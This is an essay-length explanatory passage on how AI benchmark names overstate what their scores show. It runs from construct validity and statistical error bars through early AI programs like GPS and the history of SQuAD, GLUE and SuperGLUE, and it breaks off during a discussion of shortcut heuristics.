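# Benchmark names as claims about intelligence: how narrow AI tests came to be described as measures of general intelligence

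## What a benchmark measures and what its name claims

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a research community adopts to compare systems. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new method works. Most benchmarks are narrow, with hundreds or thousands of similar questions, but their names and descriptions often suggest a much broader ability. GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and in 2024 the AI company Anthropic presented its model's GPQA score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use that case to work out how much such a score can support.

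Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century over what intelligence tests measure, and AI researchers have borrowed much of the vocabulary of that debate to discuss benchmarks.

### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gives definitions that fit most of the field. A task is a particular specification of a problem, such as answering arithmetic word problems. A dataset is a collection of examples, here the word problems and their answers. A metric summarizes a system's outputs as a single number, most often the percentage of correct answers. A dataset and metric together become a benchmark once researchers take them to represent some task or ability and a community adopts them as its shared means of comparison.

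One can define a task by describing it in words ("answer questions about a passage") or by pointing to a dataset, a distinction that Raji and colleagues take from the computational linguist David Schlangen. Machine-learning researchers mostly point to a dataset. In practice, then, the task is answering the questions in that dataset, and the description in words may cover much more.

A score of 90% means little without other scores on the same questions to compare it with. The usual comparison is a human baseline, the score of a particular group of people, which is then treated as "human level". That baseline depends on who the people were and how the researchers combined their answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on natural-language understanding, recommends that researchers report how many people answered each item, what training they had,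 and whether the final figure is an average of individual scores or a majority vote. That last choice alone can determine whether a model scores above the baseline. Suppose five people each get 80% of the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average is 80%, but their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, so a model that scores 90% would beat the average but not the majority vote.

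*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting human performance only if the documentation explains how the researchers obtained the figure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter standard. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities; there is no generally accepted definition or test for it.) The human baseline should come from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Specialists would score higher on a science test than such a sample, so "above the human baseline" can describe very different achievements.

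### Four claims from one score

Imagine a benchmark with the title Mathematical Reasoning Test. It holds 1,000 word problems, and a model gets 900 of them right. People might conclude any of these things:

- The model answered 90% of these problems correctly.
- It would answer about 90% of similar problems correctly.
- It has the ability in the title, mathematical reasoning.
- It is generally intelligent.

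All four claims rest on the same number, but they need very different amounts of further evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The claim that "it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook" needs fairly little further evidence, but the claim that "it has reached expert human reasoning in mathematics" needs much more, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems provide little evidence about these.

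Even the modest claim about these 1,000 problems needs a correct answer key, a record of the settings, and preferably more than one run. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their scores can vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for such tests, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

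### From these questions to others like them

Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have given the two narrower claims separate names. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A reliable difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore not show which is better on questions of that kind, according to NIST's *New Report* on the work.

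*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the uncertainty in a benchmark score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a model that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 1.9 points either way, from 88.1% to 91.9%. If someone repeatedly drew 1,000 new questions from the same pool and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average over the pool.

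Miller openly states that the formula treats the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population of questions. Benchmark makers rarely have such a population to draw from. Raji and colleagues found that the collections that claimed to be the most general looked like samples of convenience, put together from what was easily available. If all 1,000 word problems came from one publisher's textbooks, the interval applies at best to that publisher's problems. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) had already described the proper procedure in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. To establish what psychologists call content validity, test makers first define the universe of items and then sample systematically within it.

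The interval can also be too narrow when questions are related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions in only 588 groups, because many questions share a passage. A model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. The same correction would widen the 1.9 points in the example to more than 5. If the questions were in the model's training data, its score may reflect recall, which no formula based on the number of questions will detect. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private for that reason.

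Comparisons between models need an even wider margin. By Miller's formulas, two models that both score near 90% on separate samples of 1,000 questions must differ by about 2.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, a smaller gap is enough, about 1.9 points when the correlation between their question-by-question scores is 0.5. Published rankings often ignore this. *evalci* re-analyzes one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

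All of this concerns the precision of the score, which has no bearing on whether the title is accurate. Testing the model on a million word problems would shrink the interval almost to nothing, but the score would still estimate only how well the model does word problems.

### From questions to an ability

Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, which a test may try to measure by counting right answers. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the named construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, defines validity more loosely, saying that a valid measure represents what matters to the phenomenon.

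Cronbach and Meehl, who worked out the idea in 1955, explain it with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) That correlation needs no interpretation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks for other correlations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety interpretation. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which supports it further by making the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

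Later psychologists called the two halves of this pattern convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it can be distinguished from measures of other constructs. For the word problems, one would want high scorers also to do well at, say, proofs and problems in unfamiliar formats, and one would want to rule out other explanations of a high score, such as memory of published solutions. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such evidence in the original GPQA paper and found no reported correlations with other explicit tests of reasoning, and no clear way to separate reasoning from specialist knowledge and memorization. They examined only that paper, so other studies could supply some of the missing evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies both checks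 to fifty-six benchmarks, cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a score for general capability. This is a problem of discriminant validity, because a developer could improve the "safety" score just by building a more capable model.

A deeper difficulty is that the checks presuppose a theory of the construct. Researchers have to know what mathematical reasoning should and should not be associated with. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological network, and admitted that psychology's networks were vague and incomplete. Salaudeen and colleagues report that AI research has no explicit network. If researchers agree on few consequences of "reasoning", almost any result is compatible with a system having it.

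If a benchmark score is useful, the construct behind it doesn't always matter. Suppose Olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy on textbook linear algebra. A buyer who needs a model for linear algebra can then use the Olympiad score without settling what mathematical reasoning is. Salaudeen and colleagues accept this, and it seems right, but the prediction needs its own evidence and supports a claim only about linear algebra. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," so the same benchmark can be good evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another.

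When two tests have the same name, people may assume they measure the same thing, a mistake psychologists call the jingle fallacy. The warning goes back to the psychologists Thorndike and Kelley, as *Uncovering jingle and jangle fallacies* (2024) notes, and researchers have since found cases in work on empathy, mindfulness and identity. *Naming measurement instruments* (2025), a researcher's blog post, compares the mistake to buying almond milk when you meant to buy ordinary milk. The researcher stopped trusting the names of psychological scales and now goes straight to the questions. Readers of AI results would benefit from doing the same. One "reasoning" benchmark may consist of chemistry questions and another of visual puzzles, and whether the same models do well on both has to be tested.

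### Two meanings of general intelligence

The widest of the four claims is also ambiguous, because "general intelligence" has two meanings. The psychological meaning goes back to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 compared how finely English schoolchildren could tell apart tones, weights and shades with their examination results and with teachers' and schoolmates' opinions of them. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", alongside elements specific to each. Across the ten activities he examined, the ratio of the shared part to the specific part ranged from 15:1 to 1:4. General intelligence in this sense is what performance on many mental tests has in common, and psychologists infer it from how scores vary together across many people.

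So no single test can isolate it. The American psychologist Edwin Boring said this directly in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the article that contains his much-repeated remark, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting definition, to be used until observation justified a broader one. He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much wider.

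US Army testing had put the average American's "mental age" at about fourteen, and the public took this to mean a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that only the capacity in the tests stopped growing at that age, while knowledge and skill kept accumulating. The army had competent surgeons who scored low. Lippmann (1922) had warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that a numerical result makes it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule. Someone could defend the Mathematical Reasoning Test in Boring's way, by declaring that mathematical reasoning is whatever the test tests. The claim about ability would then be true by definition and would add nothing to the claim about word problems.

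AI researchers, by contrast, usually take general intelligence to mean competence across a wide range of tasks and settings, or the capacity to learn new ones. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in 1997, meant systems usable in essentially any work that would otherwise need a human mind. A few years later, Shane Legg independently coined the term again for a book whose description of AGI included learning to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Some definitions, including the one the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019, focus almost entirely on learning.

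Evidence of general intelligence in the psychological sense does not establish it in the AI sense. Scores across a large group of AI models might rise and fall together on every test in a collection, which would point to a strong common factor, even if none of the models could learn from experience. Evidence for the psychological sense has to come from many different tests and many test-takers, while evidence for the AI sense has to cover a wide range of abilities. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention, learning and social cognition. They would test each with several private tasks in different formats and report a profile instead of a single score. They found large gaps in existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). In their scheme, the 1,000 word problems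 would provide part of the evidence on reasoning and problem solving but leave most of the other faculties untested.

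## Ambitious program names and modest dataset names, 1957–2015

### The General Problem Solver

AI researchers were aiming at competence across many tasks forty years before anyone used the term AGI. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, working at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, began a program they called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). But all its methods were specific to elementary logic. They wanted GPS to solve many kinds of problem in the way people do.

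They recorded people thinking aloud over logic problems and noticed that people often chose whichever step would bring them closer to the goal. GPS used the same strategy, called means-ends analysis. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, explain it with a journey from a university in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The program compares the current situation with the goal and picks out the most important difference, in this case more than 2,000 miles. It then looks for an action that reduces this difference, such as a flight. The traveller has no ticket and is not at an airport, so buying a ticket and getting to the airport become new problems. The program applies the same procedure to these and to any further problems they produce.

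In practice, GPS worked on puzzles in a formal notation. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) works through the puzzle of turning "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Three changes are enough: replacing "if not P then Q" with "P or Q", swapping P and Q, and swapping the two halves of the whole expression. To find such changes, GPS listed the differences between the two expressions and used a table to look up the rules that might remove each kind of difference.

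Newell gave two reasons for the program's name. One was an "aspiration" that GPS should handle a wide range of tasks. The other was that its organization was in many respects independent of the task. This was true, because the core of the program contained nothing about logic or any other subject. Anything specific to a subject was in a separate part called a task environment.

But the 1963 version had only two complete task environments, one for logic and one for missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying two groups across a river in a small boat without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. A programmer had to write each environment by hand, including the permitted moves, the routines for comparing two situations and the order of importance of the differences. The moves in the river puzzle didn't fit the format of the logic rules, so they needed a separate routine.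 The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment 2,100 and the river puzzle 900.

Later versions of GPS solved a variety of other puzzles, but only after someone had done this preparation. Laird and Rosenbloom count this dependence among the program's main weaknesses, because much of the insight in solving a problem lies in knowing which actions and which features of the situation matter. A person planning the trip to Menlo Park has to realize that tickets are relevant and the color of the taxi is not, whereas GPS was given that knowledge. GPS could also pursue deeper and deeper subproblems without taking account of the larger problem. People working on logic would sometimes sketch a rough plan, fill in some details and go back to the sketch, and neither GPS nor its successor with a planning stage matched their flexibility.

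Raji and colleagues write that GPS ultimately failed. This seems fair if the program is judged by its name, but harsh otherwise, since means-ends analysis became a staple of later planning software. They also report that researchers at the time mostly blamed the implementation rather than the idea of a general-purpose problem solver, so the goal outlived the program. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects this and several other early forecasts. Newell later described GPS as the first program with "pretensions to generality".

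### McDermott on wishful names

McDermott (1976) used GPS as an example in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the best-known complaint about names in AI. He wrote as an AI researcher who worried that his field was close to "crackpottery". Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to the faults he was mocking.

In programming, a mnemonic is a name that helps people remember what a piece of code is for. McDermott called a mnemonic wishful when it named an ability the programmer hoped for. His examples included UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and he spent three pages on "is a", a label for links between items in a store of knowledge. People read an "is a" link from CANARY to BIRD to mean that canaries are birds, but the program has only a pointer from one symbol to another, and the rest of the code determines what it can do with that pointer.

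Suppose a researcher names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. Renaming the loop would not change the program's output, so if observers would stop believing that the program understands after the name changed, their belief came from the name. McDermott thought that the researcher would be the first person to be fooled. His remedy, which Mitchell quotes, was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it "implements some part of understanding".

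Nobody could maintain a large program full of labels like G0034, but McDermott's suggestion for GPS was more practical. By 1976, he wrote, the initials had come to stand for "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but the full name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* reproduces his suggestion to call it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. That name accurately describes means-ends analysis, in which the program searches a network of possible situations connected by actions, using features of the current situation as a guide.

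McDermott's name leaves out the separation between the core and the task environments, which was the best reason to call the program "general". But in that sense "general" describes how the program is organized, and most people who heard "General Problem Solver" would have taken it to describe what the program could solve. McDermott allowed that a researcher might earn a name like UNDERSTAND by producing the evidence first. He was writing about code, and Mitchell later extended his term to the names of benchmarks.

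### Chess as a test of intelligence

People can make large claims about a test with a plain name, as they did with chess. Newell took up chess in 1954, after Oliver Selfridge's talk on pattern recognition persuaded him that computers could run complex intelligent systems. Laird and Rosenbloom say he chose it because people considered it a difficult form of thought. If a machine could play well, its designers might learn how thinking works.

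The obstacle in chess was the number of possible move sequences. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 1.5 million sequences. Human players consider very few of these. Newell wanted to reproduce the rules of thumb by which they choose, and in 1957–58 he, Shaw and Simon wrote a program intended to simulate human players. It had the modest name NSS, after their initials, and never played remarkably well.

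Chess programs improved by moving away from that aim. Newell had worked out that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess, which was too many to store in 1958. Some twenty years later, a chance conversation about the figure led to a chip that stored all of them and checked them in parallel. The chip was used in a chess machine called Hi-Tech, but it had no connection with how people play.

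By then chess had also become part of Cold War rivalry, and Raji and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for national technological achievement. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. It used special-purpose chips to examine up to about 200 million positions a second, and scored positions using rules its designers had worked out with help from strong players.

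Deep Blue's victory undermined the main reason for treating chess as a test of intelligence, which was the assumption that playing well requires abilities that are also useful elsewhere. That assumption is plausible for people, who have to learn the game with a general-purpose mind, but Deep Blue played at the highest level and could do nothing else. Even if fast, well-directed search is itself a kind of intelligence, the match was evidence only about chess.

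Mitchell notes that some people nevertheless hailed Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", which assumes that every improvement in a program lies on a continuous path to AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to be wary of games in particular. Getting computers to play checkers at an adult level was comparatively easy, he observed, while giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was very hard. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to how much a machine's success at it proves.

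### The common task framework

Other researchers avoided the question of intelligence by testing systems on jobs that somebody wanted done. The word "benchmark" had a similarly practical origin in computing, where it first referred to tests that helped buyers compare machines. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation's Standard EDP Reports compared computers on prototype tasks so that customers did not have to weigh every feature of every machine. By 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of mock programs when it bought computers. The tests copied functions such as file management and word processing because buyers wanted to know how well a machine would handle them.

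In speech recognition and machine translation, the change came in the mid-1980s. Pierce, an influential critic, had complained of a field "deceived by the glamour" of would-be theories when it should have looked at actual performance. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded with what became known as the common task framework. As Raji and colleagues describe it, following the statistician David Donoho, it has three elements:

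- a public set of training data, in which each example comes with measurements and the correct label
- a group of enrolled competitors, who all try to derive a rule that predicts the labels
- a neutral referee, who receives each competitor's rule and scores it.

For speech recognition, the training data might be recordings with transcripts. The referee runs each system on recordings the competitors have not seen and counts the errors. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, missed or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a system gets 60 words wrong, misses 30 and inserts 10 in a recording of 1,000 words, its word error rate is 10%.

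Every competitor was scored the same way, whether it used an elegant theory of language or a crude statistical method. This answered Pierce, because an impressive explanation could no longer make up for poor performance, and researchers couldn't choose favorable examples. The framework also made research faster. According to the linguist Kenneth Church, researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour. Major breakthroughs remained rare, but people could see small improvements add up.

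Similar evaluations followed for information retrieval, for identifying the intended sense of a word, and for face recognition. FERET, a US government program for face recognition, began in 1993. NIST later reported that before then, researchers had published results on a common database for only a few face-recognition algorithms, so there was no way to make an informed comparison of the algorithms.

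The framework gave good evidence for limited claims because the test closely resembled the job. Someone who needs transcripts of broadcasts can learn a lot from an error rate on broadcast recordings. But none of the framework's three elements requires a useful task. Jelinek and Wayne's projects happened to have practical tasks, and others could apply the same procedure to any labelled data.

The UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository, founded in 1987, is an early example. Researchers compared their methods on a few popular datasets from its collection, including measurements of irises and of wines. With a common task and an objective score, they could show that one method classified irises better than another. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, later objected that "legions" of her colleagues had pursued the best iris or mushroom classifier with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

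### MNIST and ImageNet

Two image collections became the standard tests of the following decades. MNIST, from 1998, consists of small pictures of handwritten digits, and a system has to identify the digit in each one. The name is short for Modified NIST, so it refers to the source of the pictures, not to an ability. ImageNet, from 2009, is a far larger collection of photographs, sorted by what they show.

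Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, cite both as examples of more modest description than that of later benchmarks. They point out that the original papers called the collections "datasets" or "databases" and presented them as a way to assess a model's accuracy. The title of the 2009 paper calls ImageNet a "large-scale hierarchical image database".

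By contrast, Raji and colleagues treat ImageNet as one of their two main examples of a benchmark with claims to generality. They quote the same 2009 paper's description of ImageNet as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". ImageNet had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular collections of the time. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, said in 2017 that it was an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". In 2019 she called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision, meaning a goal that would guide the field towards artificial visual intelligence.

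Both accounts are right about the words they quote. The grandest statements came eight and ten years after the paper, when ImageNet was already famous, so they are weak evidence of how its creators described it in 2009. But "the most comprehensive" is from 2009, so the ambition for the collection was there from the start. That phrase is about how much of the visual world the photographs cover, not whether a model with a high score can see as people do. Sühr and colleagues have the stronger argument about what the score means.

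Even a complete catalogue of the world's objects would test only whether a model can name what is in a photograph. Vision also includes judging distances and anticipating where a moving object will go. But a model that labels such a catalogue correctly can seem to recognize everything. By 2018, Raji and colleagues report, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever was pointing to better ImageNet results as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI.

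## Language benchmarks named after understanding, 2016–2021

### SQuAD and the headlines of January 2018

After ImageNet, language researchers built their own large datasets and often named them after mental abilities. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) at Stanford University released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), citing ImageNet as an example of how a large dataset can drive a field forward. They presented SQuAD as a test of reading comprehension, which they defined as the ability to read a text and answer questions about it.

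The test gives a system a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question, and the system has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question. According to one paragraph, precipitation forms when droplets collide with other drops or ice crystals "within a cloud". The question is where droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and the correct answer is "within a cloud". Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote more than 100,000 such questions about 536 articles.

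This format makes scoring easy, because a computer can compare the marked words with the reference answers. It also leaves out much of what people do when they read. The system never has to put an answer into its own words, and it never had to detect that a paragraph contained no answer until a second version added unanswerable questions in 2018. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that their questions were more constrained than the interpretative ones in advanced school tests. Of the 192 questions they examined by hand, only 13.6% required combining information from several sentences. Their own simple statistical model found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so its main difficulty was choosing exactly which words to mark.

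SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system marks "monsoon trough", the answer is wrong under exact match. For F1, both marked words are correct, so precision is 1, but they are only two of the reference's four words, not counting "the", so recall is 0.5. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

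The monsoon example comes from the human answers. At least three crowdworkers answered each test question, at a recommended pace of five questions every two minutes. To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer to each question against the others. On the first version of the test, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. They lost points mostly by including or leaving out inessential words, and seldom because they disagreed about the answer itself.

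On SQuAD 1.1, the version most later systems used, humans scored 82.304 for exact match and 91.221 for F1, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). In January 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba announced an exact-match score of 82.44, and a Microsoft system reached 82.65, leads of 0.14 and 0.35 points over the human score. On F1 both systems scored between 88 and 89, below the human baseline. Mitchell quotes a headline from the time, "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

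The exact-match result supports only the claim that the two systems reproduced a crowdworker's exact choice of words very slightly more often than another crowdworker did. Even that is doubtful, since the human score had differed by more than five points between two versions of the same test. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, measured human F1 on SQuAD by a different method and got 80.7, nearly ten points below the 90.5 originally reported. The systems of January 2018 were far ahead of people on F1 if the human score was 80.7, but behind them by SQuAD's own baseline.

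### The nine tasks in GLUE

SQuAD tested one skill, and a system built for it might be useless for anything else. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wrote in *GLUE* that people's ability to understand language is general, flexible and robust, while most language software was designed for a single task and struggled with unfamiliar material. To encourage more general systems, they combined nine tasks in the General Language Understanding Evaluation.

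The table shows what a system had to decide in each task, and the scores that *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported for people and for BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average. The models BERT, ELMo and BigBird share their names with characters from the children's programme *Sesame Street*.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | People | BERT |
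|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 |
| QQP | Are these two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
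| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow if a noun replaces the pronoun? | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |

All nine GLUE tasks are in English, and a typical item is a sentence or a pair of sentences. Eight are classification tasks with two or three possible answers, and the ninth asks for a rating. None requires a system to write, hold a conversation or follow an argument over several pages. Four of the tasks concern whether one piece of text follows from or answers another, and one of these, QNLI, is SQuAD in a different format.

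Wang and colleagues took all of GLUE's tasks from existing datasets that the field already considered worthwhile, and aimed for variety in genre, difficulty and amount of training data. They did not start from a theory of the parts of understanding and look for a test of each. Raji and colleagues write that GLUE's creators got about thirty proposals for tasks from colleagues and filtered them by practical criteria such as licensing. This seems to describe GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, because the words they quote about the filtering are in the SuperGLUE paper. The criticism that the choice of tasks depended on what was available applies to both benchmarks.

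The organizers calculated a GLUE score by averaging the measures within each task and then averaging the nine tasks with equal weight. WNLI had fewer than 150 test items and QQP had 391,000, but a gain of nine points on either raised the total by one. The scales also differ. Uninformed guessing scores about 0 on CoLA, because the measure is a correlation, while a system could get 65% on WNLI by always giving the more common answer. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff, the critic of iris and mushroom classification, who called comparability across such tasks a "mirage" produced by measures that have the same range but different meanings.

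### How machines passed the human baseline on GLUE

GLUE appeared in April 2018 without a human score for the whole collection. A year later, when the best system had reached 83.9, Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers to supply one. For each task, the workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples. Five workers then labelled each test item, up to 500 per task, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The human score was 87.1.

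Nangia and Bowman's estimate of human performance is the score of a panel of five crowdworkers with only brief training. Combining their answers by vote gives a higher score than one of them would typically get, but experts could do better. On CoLA, linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3, almost five points more than the crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate "conservative" in the paper's subtitle, but others dropped that qualification when they used the number as "human performance".

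QQP shows why brief training matters. BERT beat people there by about 11 points after training on 364,000 labelled pairs of questions. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write concise instructions that matched the labels. A system can learn an unstated labelling convention from hundreds of thousands of examples, but a person probably can't learn it from 20. Nangia and Bowman checked this by looking only at items on which all five workers agreed, which should remove many of the unclear cases. On those items people scored 93.7 overall and BERT 83.5, a wider gap than before. When they limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its score on the full test fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

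By early July 2019, about six weeks after the human baseline appeared, a system called XLNet had scored 88.4. Much of the final jump came from WNLI, the smallest task. For a year, no system had beaten the 65% that comes from always giving the more common answer. Then researchers found a way to generate additional training examples automatically, and the best WNLI score rose to 90.4. Because WNLI is one of nine equally weighted tasks, that improvement added 2.8 points to the total score. Without it, XLNet would have scored about 85.6 and remained below the human baseline.

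GLUE's creators also wrote a separate diagnostic test of 1,100 items on particular features of language, such as double negation. "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. Language researchers scored 0.80 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The leading systems scored 0.42 in the same summer that machines passed people on the main score. The comparison is a little unfair to the machines, because experts took the diagnostic test while beginners set the main baseline, and the diagnostic items were chosen to be revealing rather than typical. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that the main score measured general language understanding.

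### SuperGLUE and "general AI"

The same research community replaced GLUE almost at once with *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). It kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and the pronoun problem in a new version, and added six. Four of the eight tasks involve answering questions, some about whole paragraphs. In one of the shorter tasks, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to decide whether this happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut.

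The SuperGLUE team sent out an open call for tasks, received about thirty proposals and discarded many because of their licences or complicated formats. They tested BERT and human workers on the remaining tasks and dropped those that were too hard for people or too easy for BERT. On one rejected task, recognizing paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%.

Leaving out tasks on which machines already matched or beat people was a sensible way to make SuperGLUE last, but it makes the comparison with people hard to interpret. At the launch, people scored 89.8 and the best BERT system 71.5. Because of how the tasks were chosen, that gap did not measure the overall distance between human and machine understanding. A later machine win also did not show that machines were better than people on a representative sample of language tasks.

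The human scores also rested on few questions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* points out that SuperGLUE's creators took the scores for four tasks from those tasks' earlier papers. For most of the others, they used the majority vote of five trained workers on 100 test items. People scored 89% on one of these tasks, BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions typed into Google. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about six points either way. An error that size on one of the eight tasks can move the overall average by almost 0.8 points.

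In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT, scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, half a point above the human baseline. Microsoft announced, as Raji and colleagues quote it, that "DeBERTa surpassing human performance on SuperGLUE marks an important milestone toward general AI." Its researchers cautioned that the model was still well short of human-level language understanding, because people can take on a new task with few or no examples. "General" would normally imply that ability, but SuperGLUE didn't test it. DeBERTa's developers had trained it further on labelled examples of the SuperGLUE tasks.

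In under five years, the public claim grew from better reading to progress towards general AI. The evidence also improved, from one format to eight tasks with some variety. But the only evidence for extending the claim from eight English tasks to general AI was the same half-point lead.

### High scores through shortcuts

A system can also do well on a benchmark without using the ability in its name. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this for MNLI, the GLUE task with the most training data. A system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They suspected that models were relying on three rules of thumb:

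- **Word overlap:** the second sentence follows if all its words are in the first. By this rule, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer".
- **Word sequence:** the second sentence follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The judge near the lawyer slept" would imply "The lawyer slept".
- **Complete phrase:** the second sentence follows if it is a grammatical unit of the first. "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" would imply "The judge slept".

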